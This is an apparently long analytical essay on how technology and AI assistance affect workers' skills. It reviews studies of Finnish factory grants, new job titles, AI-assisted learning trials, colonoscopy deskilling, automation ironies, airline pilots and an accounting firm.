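The contrast with 1950 is probably due partly to what the plants made. A plant that makes the same valve all year can work out the method once, in an office, and leave the operator to watch the machine. If every order is different, someone has to solve new problems on the shop floor. But these studies show only that new equipment, custom work and higher skill requirements arrived together. Custom work might have required operators with more skill whatever machines the plants had bought.

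### More machines, the same kinds of worker

Finnish factories provide a better test of cause and effect, and their mix of skills hardly changed after they invested in new technology. Regional offices in Finland gave manufacturers grants towards new technology, typically about €100,000 for a computer-controlled machine tool, often with a robot or new software. They turned down about 15 per cent of applications. *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2022) compared firms that received grants with firms that were turned down, using data from 1994 to 2018. All of these firms had wanted to invest, and the two groups had been growing at similar rates. The researchers also used officials' written evaluations to estimate each firm's chance of winning a grant, and adjusted for differences in that chance.

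Winning a grant led firms to invest more and, over the next five years, to employ 23 per cent more people. It had no detectable effect on the share of graduates or of production workers. The estimate for average education was precise enough to rule out a change of more than 0.15 years. The researchers also found no clear change in workers' school grades, wages, or scores on the cognitive tests that Finnish men take for military service.

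Hirvonen and colleagues attribute these results to how the firms used the machines. A robot can replace a welder by making the same seams more cheaply, or it can make longer seams than a welder could, which lets the firm sell something new. In their applications, 91 per cent of firms cited reasons of the second kind, such as new products or changing demand. A piston manufacturer the researchers visited said of its latest model, "With the old technologies, we couldn't make these pistons." Its production workers had to learn to use a robot and a new machine tool, and its development team had to learn new programming software. The investment did not change the staff's mix of education levels.

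The piston factory suggests how the Finnish and valve-making results could both be right. Schooling, school grades and military test scores describe what people brought to the job, mostly from their youth. A machinist who learns to run a robot still has the same schooling and the same occupation. The valve studies, however, looked at what the operator's job required. A firm can therefore keep hiring the same sort of people while their work becomes more skilled.

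However, the Finnish data would look the same if workers elsewhere had learned very little. The flat wages are weak evidence of this, since people who acquire a scarce skill can usually ask for more pay. The result also comes mainly from small and medium-sized firms making specialised goods in small batches, and Hirvonen and colleagues warn that it may not apply to cement, steel, high-volume assembly or office technology. Finnish manufacturers employed increasingly educated workers throughout the period, whether or not they won a grant, so something other than these machines must explain much of that trend.

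### Work that did not exist in 1970

New tasks sometimes become numerous enough to form a job with its own name. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) define new work as job titles that appear for the first time in the US Census Bureau's index of occupations. The Bureau adds a title once enough people use it to describe their job on its forms. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

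Earlier researchers had to estimate how many people did new work from the index of job titles alone. If 5 per cent of an occupation's titles were new, they assumed that 5 per cent of its workers held them, which implied that about a third of American workers did new work. Autor, Chin and colleagues matched individual workers' written answers, taken from confidential survey records, to the nearest title. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. They linked only about a third of these workers' jobs to technology. Other workers had titles such as "conference planner", which arose more from changes in income and taste.

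Young and highly educated people are the most likely to do new work. Among people in the same detailed occupation, industry and county, those with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to have a new job title than those who had only finished high school. Workers under 30 were the most likely to have a new title, and those aged 55 to 64 were the least likely.

The kind of new work has also changed. In 1950, more than four in ten people in new jobs did production or clerical work, which paid mid-range wages, whereas in the recent data more than four in ten were professionals or managers. Among people with less than four years of college, new work has shifted from factory and office jobs towards health and personal services, which typically pay less. A clerk in her fifties whose job disappears is therefore poorly placed to benefit from new work, even if the economy is creating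 plenty of it.

On average, people in new jobs earn 15.6 log points more than other workers, mostly because new jobs tend to appear in well-paid occupations. Compared with similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, they earn only 1.8 log points more, or just under 2 per cent. The difference is 3.8 log points for jobs linked to technology and 1.0 for the rest.

The wage premium for new job titles is larger for more recent ones. It is 4.7 log points for titles introduced between 2000 and 2018, 1.6 for those from the previous two decades, and slightly below zero for those from the 1970s. Autor, Chin and colleagues take this as a sign that new expertise pays well while it is scarce and less well as more people acquire it. The figures alone cannot rule out that the latest new jobs were better from the start.

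People in new jobs might also earn more because they were abler to begin with. But the researchers followed individuals from the 1940 census to the 1950 one and found that those who had previously done new work earned relatively more, even after allowing for whether they were still doing it. This suggests some of them had learned something of lasting value. The 1 per cent pay premium for new jobs not linked to technology is weak evidence of greater skill, and some of those job titles may be new names for old work.

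Demand for a product can also create new work. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* compares American counties where the government commissioned large factories during the Second World War with similar counties. The share of workers in new jobs did not differ between the two groups in 1940, but by 1950 it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with these factories. The national share was 7.2 per cent, so the effect was small but not trivial. People who had lived in the factory counties in 1940 were also more likely to be doing new work ten years later, so the new jobs did not all go to newcomers.

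### Four conditions and how well they hold

Jobs in these cases tended to become more skilled when the machine removed simpler tasks, when the employer combined the remaining tasks, when new tasks appeared, and when somebody paid for training. Some of these conditions explain much more than others.

At Cabot, removing simple tasks was neither necessary nor sufficient to make jobs more skilled. The clerks upstairs took on broader jobs before imaging had removed any tasks, and if the bank had kept the old divisions between jobs, imaging would mainly have let a clerk who checked signatures check more of them. Removing simple tasks can also make skill matter more without making anyone more skilled. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment by Jia and colleagues (2024) with 40 agents who sold credit cards by telephone. For half of them, an AI system made the first calls and passed on the customers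 who seemed interested. These agents were more likely to make a sale, but the best were 2.8 times more likely to do so than the worst, because they wrote better scripts and could answer questions for which nobody had trained them.

**Combining the remaining tasks.** The bank supports this condition best, because the two floors had the same employer, the same technology and similar staff. But their tasks and managers differed, so the comparison is far from an experiment. Variety alone does not explain the result, since the proof machine operator had more varied work than the image balancer but earned less. Under the expertise model, merging three easy jobs should produce a job that is still easy to enter. The merged job upstairs was harder because it included a task that none of the separate jobs had contained, working out how one problem with an account would affect the others.

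**Adding new tasks.** This seems to be the most general of the four, since it covers the exceptions clerks, the mill operators reading their screens and the piston workers learning to use a robot. It also explains why the same machine can have different effects in different factories, depending on whether the owner uses it to make the old product more cheaply or to make a new one. But a new task makes a job more skilled only if it is harder than the job's existing tasks. Monitoring a reliable machine, for example, was a new task for the operators of early tape-controlled machines, but it did not make them more skilled. Checking an AI system's output may or may not make a job more skilled.

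Cabot trained people on both floors, so training cannot explain why one floor got broader jobs and the other narrower ones. It did affect who could do the new jobs. Downstairs, most proof machine operators needed only a week of classes and some help to become image balancers. Upstairs, training taught clerks to use the computers and follow the procedures, but managers found it much harder to teach them to "see the whole picture".

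Managers began to look for that ability when hiring instead. They asked applicants to describe problems they had solved at school or in earlier jobs, and required several supervisors to approve each hire. The new process favoured people who had been to college, whom the department had not previously recruited. The training took 80 hours and also led managers to raise pay, because competitors valued the new skills. An employer who wants to avoid that expense has a reason to keep jobs narrow.

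High-school graduates had held almost all of the 180 jobs that disappeared upstairs. The bank did not have to lay anyone off because so many people left each year. But later applicants with the same education found fewer openings, and the remaining jobs were harder to get.

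## Do people who work with AI gain skill or only borrow it?

The bank had to train its clerks before they could take on harder work, but a worker with an AI assistant can often do unfamiliar work without learning it first. In most experiments so far, people did much better while they had AI, but afterwards they did no better, and sometimes worse, than people who never had it. In Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the information scientist Kevin Crowston describes such people as "basically borrowing skills from the AI". The main exception is a study of customer-support agents, who seem to have kept some of their gain when the AI system was down.

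### Performance and learning

Suppose a trainee scores 50 on a test without help and 80 on similar work with an AI assistant. After a month of using the assistant, the trainee might score 80 without it, still score 50, or slip to 45 for lack of practice. The score with the assistant could be 80 in all three cases, so researchers have to test the trainee again without it to tell them apart.

Studies of whether people gain skill from AI also need a comparison group, because people improve with practice whether or not they have help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 American adults worked on puzzles in which they had to put six objects in the right order. They did this alone, then for 20 minutes in which some of them could ask for help, then alone again. Between the first stage and the last, people who could get help easily sped up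 by 1.32 correctly placed objects a minute, while people with no access to help sped up by 1.95. The gap may be due to chance, but without the second group, the first group's improvement could have been mistaken for an effect of the help.

A decline is just as hard to interpret. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a month-long study in which people became worse at judging new claims alone, although talking to an AI improved their judgements at the time. The study had no comparison group, so the participants may have grown tired of the task. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that before-and-after comparisons cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of cases. One such comparison found that Polish doctors' unaided detection of growths fell after they began using AI. The paper proposes giving teams a tool in random order and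 testing each team without it.

Comparing the same people's scores with and without AI does not solve the problem either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so AI may not be the reason for the gap.

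### Three trials with a test afterwards

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied consultants at the Boston Consulting Group doing data science, which the firm would normally give to a specialist. A randomly chosen group had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and then used it, with GPT-4, on two 90-minute problems. The comparison group trained for the same time on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar public resources. The researchers chose problems that ChatGPT could not solve by itself.

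The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the comparison group in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction. Those who already knew some coding did as well in coding and statistics as data scientists working without AI. Afterwards, all the consultants answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the researchers found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better. The researchers compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. Even after using the tool, the ChatGPT group was worse than the comparison group at guessing which problems it could solve.

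The consultants may still have learned something, since the comparison group had also spent three hours on the problems and may have learned just as much. The size of the trial is also unclear. The researchers give 573 participants in their abstract, but their introduction mentions 986 consultants, of whom 487 submitted work. If different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups, the comparison would be less reliable.

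Shen and Tamkin tested learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 software engineers to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

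In Anthropic's summary of the trial, the engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. None of the engineers knew Trio beforehand, so none lost skill in it, but the AI group learned less. The quiz came straight after the task, so it cannot show whether the gap would last.

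In the first pilot, 35 per cent of the comparison group used AI even though they were supposed to work without it. Warnings did not stop this, and the researchers eventually moved to a platform that let them record participants' screens.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised it, then took an exam without books or computers. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, while others had an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4. The rest had a guided tutor, also based on GPT-4, whose instructions included the correct solution and students' usual mistakes and told it to give hints but withhold the answer.

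Students who practised with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those who used only books, and those with the guided tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the tutor group scored about the same as the book group, but the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower. The chatbot group did not think they had learned less, and the tutor group overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

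The number 17 means different things in the two trials. The engineers' average was 17 percentage points lower, although Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The students' average was only 5.4 points out of 100 lower, which is 17 per cent of the comparison group's average of 32.1. Measured in standard deviations, the gap was about 0.7 for the engineers and 0.2 for the students, but the engineers' figure is much less certain because it comes from so few people.

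### The customer-support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents who worked for a large software company. The company first tried a GPT-based assistant in August 2020, two years before ChatGPT. During written chats with customers, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore.

On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. New agents who had the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. But these figures all measure performance with the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling the faster progress a learning curve, because the new agents may only have been following its suggestions.

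"Generative AI at Work" found evidence that customer-support agents learned from an AI assistant by measuring their speed when it broke down. During large outages, agents who had used the assistant for a month handled chats hardly any faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were faster. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start improved. Those who had mostly ignored them also had months of practice but were no faster, so ordinary experience is a poor explanation. However, the agents who chose to follow the suggestions may have been quicker learners.

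The outage figures have other weaknesses. Compared with before the agents had the assistant, chats were 10 to 15 per cent shorter when it was working and 15 to 25 per cent shorter during outages. It would be strange if agents did better without help than with it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that customers may have brought different problems during outages. The records of individual chats show how long each one lasted, but not whether the agent solved the problem. Some outages also affected only part of the workforce, so some agents may still have had help.

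Managers decided when each agent would get the assistant, so apart from a small pilot this was not a randomised trial. But *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found a similar gain for weaker agents. Customers' ratings rose most for the agents who had started with the lowest ratings, and fell for those who had started with the highest. The paper leaves long-run learning to future research.

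### Other trials

Other experiments, most from 2026, have not settled the matter. A large one gives some support to the more hopeful view. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a fictional company's problem and write to their boss with a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Then, without AI, everyone explained the cause of the problem and answered questions about the case.

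With AI, people with less education scored 1.24 standard deviations higher and people with more education scored 0.83 higher, and the gap between the groups shrank by three-quarters. Once the assistant was gone, neither group did worse than similar people who had never had it, and the less educated did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. But the later questions were about the same company, so participants could have done well by remembering a diagnosis the assistant had given them. Cruces and colleagues treat the follow-up as a check on whether people had just handed the task to the assistant, and do not claim that it measures general skill.

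In a board-game experiment reported in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), the 111 players with AI averaged 27.3 discs on a 64-square board, against 21.5 for the 100 without. In the next round, when nobody had AI, the players who had used it had no reliable advantage. Those who had done best with AI tended to do worse alone, with a correlation of about −0.3. Good players would normally do well in both rounds, so the players who got most from the AI may have been those who left most of the thinking to it.

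The results of the other trials vary as much. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had briefly used AI for mathematics or reading gave up sooner and did worse when they had to work alone. It also cites an earlier study by Karny and colleagues (2024) that found an immediate benefit from AI, but no learning or loss of skill afterwards.

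### What could explain the difference

The support agents differed from the people in the other experiments in how long they used AI and in how researchers tested them.

| Study | AI model | Time with AI | What people did without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | GPT-4 | Two 90-minute tasks | Technical questions |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes | Quiz on concepts and code |
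| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Practice in four 90-minute lessons | Exam problems like the practice ones |
| Cruces and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | About 20 minutes, including the test | Questions about the same case |
| Wu and colleagues | Simulated helper, always right | 20 minutes | More puzzles of the same kind |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-family model, from 2020 | Up to several months | Ordinary customer chats |

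Part of the difference may come from how skill was tested. An agent can handle chats faster by remembering useful phrases and the right questions to ask, without understanding the software any better. An engineer who remembered some of the assistant's code would still have struggled to explain why another piece of code failed.

The school trial seems to show that hints are safer than answers, but the two chatbots also differed in accuracy. When the researchers asked the unrestricted chatbot for solutions, it was right only 51 per cent of the time, whereas the guided tutor had the solutions in its instructions. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the trial's working paper, Bastani and colleagues therefore tested whether wrong answers had misled the students. If so, exam scores should have suffered most on questions whose matching practice problem the chatbot usually got wrong. They found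 no clear sign of this for logic errors, which were by far the most common, and only a weak sign for arithmetic errors.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the unrestricted chatbot as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" This explanation is probably right, but the test does not prove it, because the estimated loss on the exam for problems the chatbot always got right was 3.5 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

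Seeing a solution does not always harm learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for those who had no help. The help included worked solutions, which show the steps as well as the result. The support agents also received complete replies they could send unchanged, and those who used them most seem to have learned most.

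Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that the agents learned because they saw how customers reacted to each reply, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the practice. This is plausible, but Tsipursky acknowledges that the studies did not test it. Cabitza and Vicente came closer to testing it in a study of 289 medical students working on simulated diagnoses. Some students received only an AI system's advice, while others also found out after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Cabitza and Vicente interpret the results as showing that what students learn depends on the kind of support they get.

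*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reports a weakness in its data. The correct answer was "positive" in every later case that tested whether students had learned a hidden diagnostic sign. Students could therefore score well either because they had learned the sign or because they had become more inclined to answer "positive".

The agents may have learned through repetition. They dealt with similar problems every day for months, and their gains during outages appeared only after they had used the assistant for some time. None of these experiments randomly varied how long people used AI, so researchers do not know whether the engineers would have caught up after three months with Trio. Time alone is unlikely to be enough, because people's unaided accuracy fell from week to week in the month-long study of judging claims.

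Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the engineers with AI into six patterns of use, and quiz scores varied with the pattern. The twelve who relied on AI to write or fix their code averaged about 33 per cent. The other twelve, who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, averaged about 69 per cent, close to the average for engineers without AI. Two engineers who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions about it scored 86 per cent. Four who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors scored 24 per cent and were the slowest group, at 31 minutes.

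These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers or more curious. Cruces and colleagues found something similar in a much larger group, where people did well on the later questions if they had used AI heavily and put sustained effort into the task. But these participants also chose how hard to work.

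The puzzle experiment comes closest to a test, because Wu and colleagues randomly varied the price of help. When help was cheap, people asked for it about twice as often, though that difference is only weakly significant. Later, working alone, they averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 seconds for people who had never had help, but they were just as accurate. People who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more. How often they asked made no clear difference to their improvement once the researchers adjusted for this effort and for initial ability. Effort was not randomly assigned, so this last result is weaker evidence than the difference in speed.

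The support study is evidence against advising everyone to rely on AI less, because the agents who followed the AI's suggestions most closely were the ones who seemed to learn. This may be because sending a good reply is part of an agent's skill, so an agent who copies one gets some practice. Pasting in code gives an engineer no practice at finding errors. The engineers without AI made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to find errors.

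None of the models in the table is from 2026, so the results may not apply to current systems. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no clear difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because the exercises rarely needed the stronger model. But accuracy greatly affected performance in the Turkish school, where Bastani and colleagues' estimates imply that the unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by about 36 points out of 100 on problems it always got right, as much as the guided tutor did. A more accurate chatbot could therefore make students look far more capable without improving their exam results. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents that write code with little prompting to reduce learning further, because composing a question at least makes people think about the task.

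### When AI makes skill matter less on the job

Even if nobody learns anything, AI can change how much skill a job requires. Crowston and Bolici explain this with a model in which a person working with AI decides what the task requires, gives the system an input, judges the output, and then accepts it, edits it or tries again. A skilled person has an advantage only if at least one of these steps is difficult.

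If the system takes its input directly from the task, and its output is easy to judge and needs little editing, a novice can do almost as well as an expert. Crowston and Bolici call this levelling and treat it as deskilling of the job. If the output is hard to judge or needs expert changes, experience keeps its value and may become more valuable. The job becomes more skilled if the system takes over an easy part completely and leaves people the hard part, as happened to credit-card agents when an AI system made the first calls for them.

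In an experiment on recreating a web page, nearly all of 50 non-programmers finished in about the same time as professionals, because an AI model wrote the code and anyone could see whether the page looked right. Medical coders, who turn patients' records into billing codes, had a harder judgement to make. A system that suggested codes made all of them faster, but it helped experienced coders most because they could quickly spot wrong suggestions. Among 97 analysts who rated investment funds, an AI system's predictions made their written explanations worse, especially those of junior analysts, who struggled to fit the predictions into their own reasoning.

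Crowston and Bolici classify six of the eleven settings they review as deskilling, four as maintaining skill and one as upskilling. They built the model to explain these same studies, so its fit with them is not an independent test. They found no case in which skill at writing prompts gave experienced workers an advantage. Cruces and colleagues later found a small advantage of this kind, because their more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant better.

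The model describes what a job requires, but Crowston and Bolici leave open whether novices who use such a system learn to do the task themselves. The two questions need separate answers. Crowston and Bolici count customer support as a case of deskilling because a less skilled agent can now do the job well, but the outages suggest that some novices became more skilled by doing it.

The best agents had little to gain from the assistant. The quality of their work fell slightly when they had it, but they followed its suggestions more often over time. The company used top agents' chats to train the assistant, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if those agents contribute fewer answers of their own, later versions may be worse at solving new problems.

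## Does it matter if people lose a skill that the machine supplies?

If support agents are skilled only with an AI assistant's help, their company loses nothing while the assistant is running. Someone who judges work by its results can also accept that people get worse at doing a task alone, as long as people and machine together do it better than people used to. This version of the compensation argument depends on only one of its premises, that the tool or a specialist will be available when needed. It can be tested in colonoscopy, where researchers have measured how well doctors do with AI, without it, and before they had it.

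### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. One standard measure of doctors' performance is the detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Detection software analyses the video and marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. From then on, the appointment date determined whether the software was used. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145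 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never got AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result, but the researchers had no data on some other factors, such as how long doctors spent inspecting the intestine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds the season as a possible explanation. Detection also fell most in the two centres where it had been highest,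 as would happen if their autumn results had been unusually good by chance.

Lack of practice is a poor explanation, because the doctors still did 47 per cent of their procedures without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be more a change in attention than a loss of ability, and it might reverse quickly.

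A Norwegian trial suggests that the deskilling effect either reverses or was smaller than it looked. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after AI was no better than their rate before it.

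Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7 per cent lower after they stopped using AI than before they started, but the data are compatible with anything from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The drop in Poland was outside that range, at about 30 per cent. However, the two studies used different measures, and the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues think the loss may disappear once the software is gone. The results for the less experienced Norwegians are harder to interpret because these doctors had well over a year of extra experience by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

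### How often the machine has to be there

There is far more evidence on what happens when the software is on. Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomised trials, which covered 36,201 procedures according to ACP's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024). *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI raised the detection rate in these trials from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent, or by roughly a fifth. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) pooled 48 trials and compared the products. The best-supported gains ranged from 15 to 26 per cent, with the largest for the system that the Polish centres used.

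These figures make it possible to work out how often AI must be available to make up for a loss of unaided skill. Let B be the detection rate before AI, U the unaided rate afterwards and A the aided rate. If AI is available in a share s of procedures, average detection is sA + (1 − s)U. This equals the old rate, B, when

s = (B − U) / (A − U).

In the Polish study, B is 28.4 and U is 22.4. Raising B by a fifth gives an A of 34.1. The break-even share is therefore 6.0 / 11.7, or about 51 per cent of procedures. If AI were available in 99 per cent, average detection would be 34.0 per cent, well above the old rate, even though the doctors had become worse at detection without it.

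The sum is only an illustration, because its figures come from different studies with different patients. Its result also changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Aided detection (%) | Unaided detection (%) | Share of procedures that need AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds a fifth to the old rate | 34.1 | 22.4 | 51% |
| AI adds 26 per cent to the old rate | 35.8 | 22.4 | 45% |
| AI adds 15 per cent to the old rate | 32.7 | 22.4 | 58% |
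| AI adds a fifth, and unaided detection falls by only 1.6 points | 34.1 | 26.8 | 22% |
| AI adds a fifth, and unaided detection falls by 10.5 points | 34.1 | 17.9 | 65% |
| AI adds a fifth to the new, lower unaided rate | 26.9 | 22.4 | Cannot break even |
| Aided detection as measured in Poland | 25.3 | 22.4 | Cannot break even |

The trials compare aided procedures with unaided ones from the same period. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if doctors in those trials had already become worse without AI, part of the apparent gain only recovered what they had lost. In that case, the one-fifth gain should be applied to the lower detection rate, and doctors using AI would still not return to their earlier rate.

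The Polish centres' results fit this gloomier reading. After AI was introduced, the detection rate in procedures that used it was 25.3 per cent, higher than in those that didn't but lower than before AI arrived. About 53 per cent of procedures in those months used AI, slightly more than the break-even share, yet the detection rate across all procedures was 24.0 per cent, also lower than before.

However, the drop from 28.4 to 25.3 per cent could be chance, and it also does not fit easily with the view that doctors had lost skill. If they had only become worse at spotting growths by themselves, the software should have made up for it. Perhaps they had also become less careful in moving the camera, since software can only mark what the camera shows. Or perhaps the patients that winter had fewer adenomas.

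Detecting growths is only a means of preventing cancer. Soleymanjahi and colleagues found that AI made no difference to the number of advanced growths found per procedure, though it slightly raised the share of procedures in which doctors found one. In Poland, doctors working without AI found almost the same number of advanced adenomas before and after AI was introduced. So the extra growths that doctors find with AI, and those they miss after losing skill, may mostly be less dangerous ones. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA, 2025) estimated that AI would prevent 11 cancers per 10,000 people but lead to 635 more intensive follow-up colonoscopies. Its panel had very little certainty about the benefits and made no recommendation for or against the software.

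Even if AI raises the average detection rate, some patients may be worse off. Someone whose appointment falls on a day without AI relies on the doctor's unaided skill, which may have declined.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The break-even sum assumes that procedures without AI are no harder than the rest. In other kinds of work, people have to take over because something has gone wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, argues that designers automate what they can and leave operators with the tasks they can't think how to automate, usually including emergencies. The operators then have to handle the hardest cases without the daily practice that used to prepare them.

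An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and then overcorrects. This kind of skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a novice again. That matters when the system fails, because an emergency demands more skill than normal running. The operator can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy attempt to correct it.

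Bainbridge thought that knowledge would fade too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators who take over suddenly also lack a feel for the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and could draw on skills that their successors would have no chance to learn. Some operators seem to have wanted to stay in practice. At one plant Bainbridge knew, the night shift switched to manual control when no managers were present.

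### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots are a good test of this argument because they supervise automatic systems for most of a flight but must be ready to take over. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different automatic systems in turn. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, but only two ever practised without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows how to move the controls.

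The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. When they flew towards the airport without either aid, they strayed from their assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often than with the autopilot, but the difference could be due to chance.

Navigation went much worse, and only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, 15 could still tune in to a beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged by two nautical miles or more where to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum height.

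The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many could not work out what. Twelve followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

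These results support Bainbridge's argument about knowledge more than her argument about hand control. But nobody had given these pilots the same test years earlier, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. Some may never have been good at diagnosing unusual faults. A 1971 experiment cited by Casner and colleagues partly fills this gap. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

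One stated purpose of cockpit automation is to free pilots to follow the progress of the flight. In a study of 16 pilots, however, they thought about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the navigation computer on, compared with 5 per cent with it off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Such a small study is weak evidence about causes, but here too, people did not obviously put the effort they saved to better use.

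### The accountants whose software worked

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European accounting firm whose accountants ran into trouble although their software never broke down. The firm had used specialised software for seven years to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The software calculated how much value the assets lost each year, for both the accounts and the tax return. This work was routine enough to automate but still difficult, because the rules for the two differ, and mismatches can build up over years and become hard to trace.

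The software removed errors that had once been common, and the tax office sent fewer queries. Accountants were still legally responsible for the software's reports, but they began to submit them without checking. They rarely opened the function that explained the calculations. One later told the researchers that there had been no danger, because the software worked.

In 2015, managers replaced the old software with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. The new system could not do the same calculations. Some months later, clients and the tax office started asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of rules, because the accountants had not realised that the old software did so. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier. It then made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals, and by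 mid-2017 their skills were improving.

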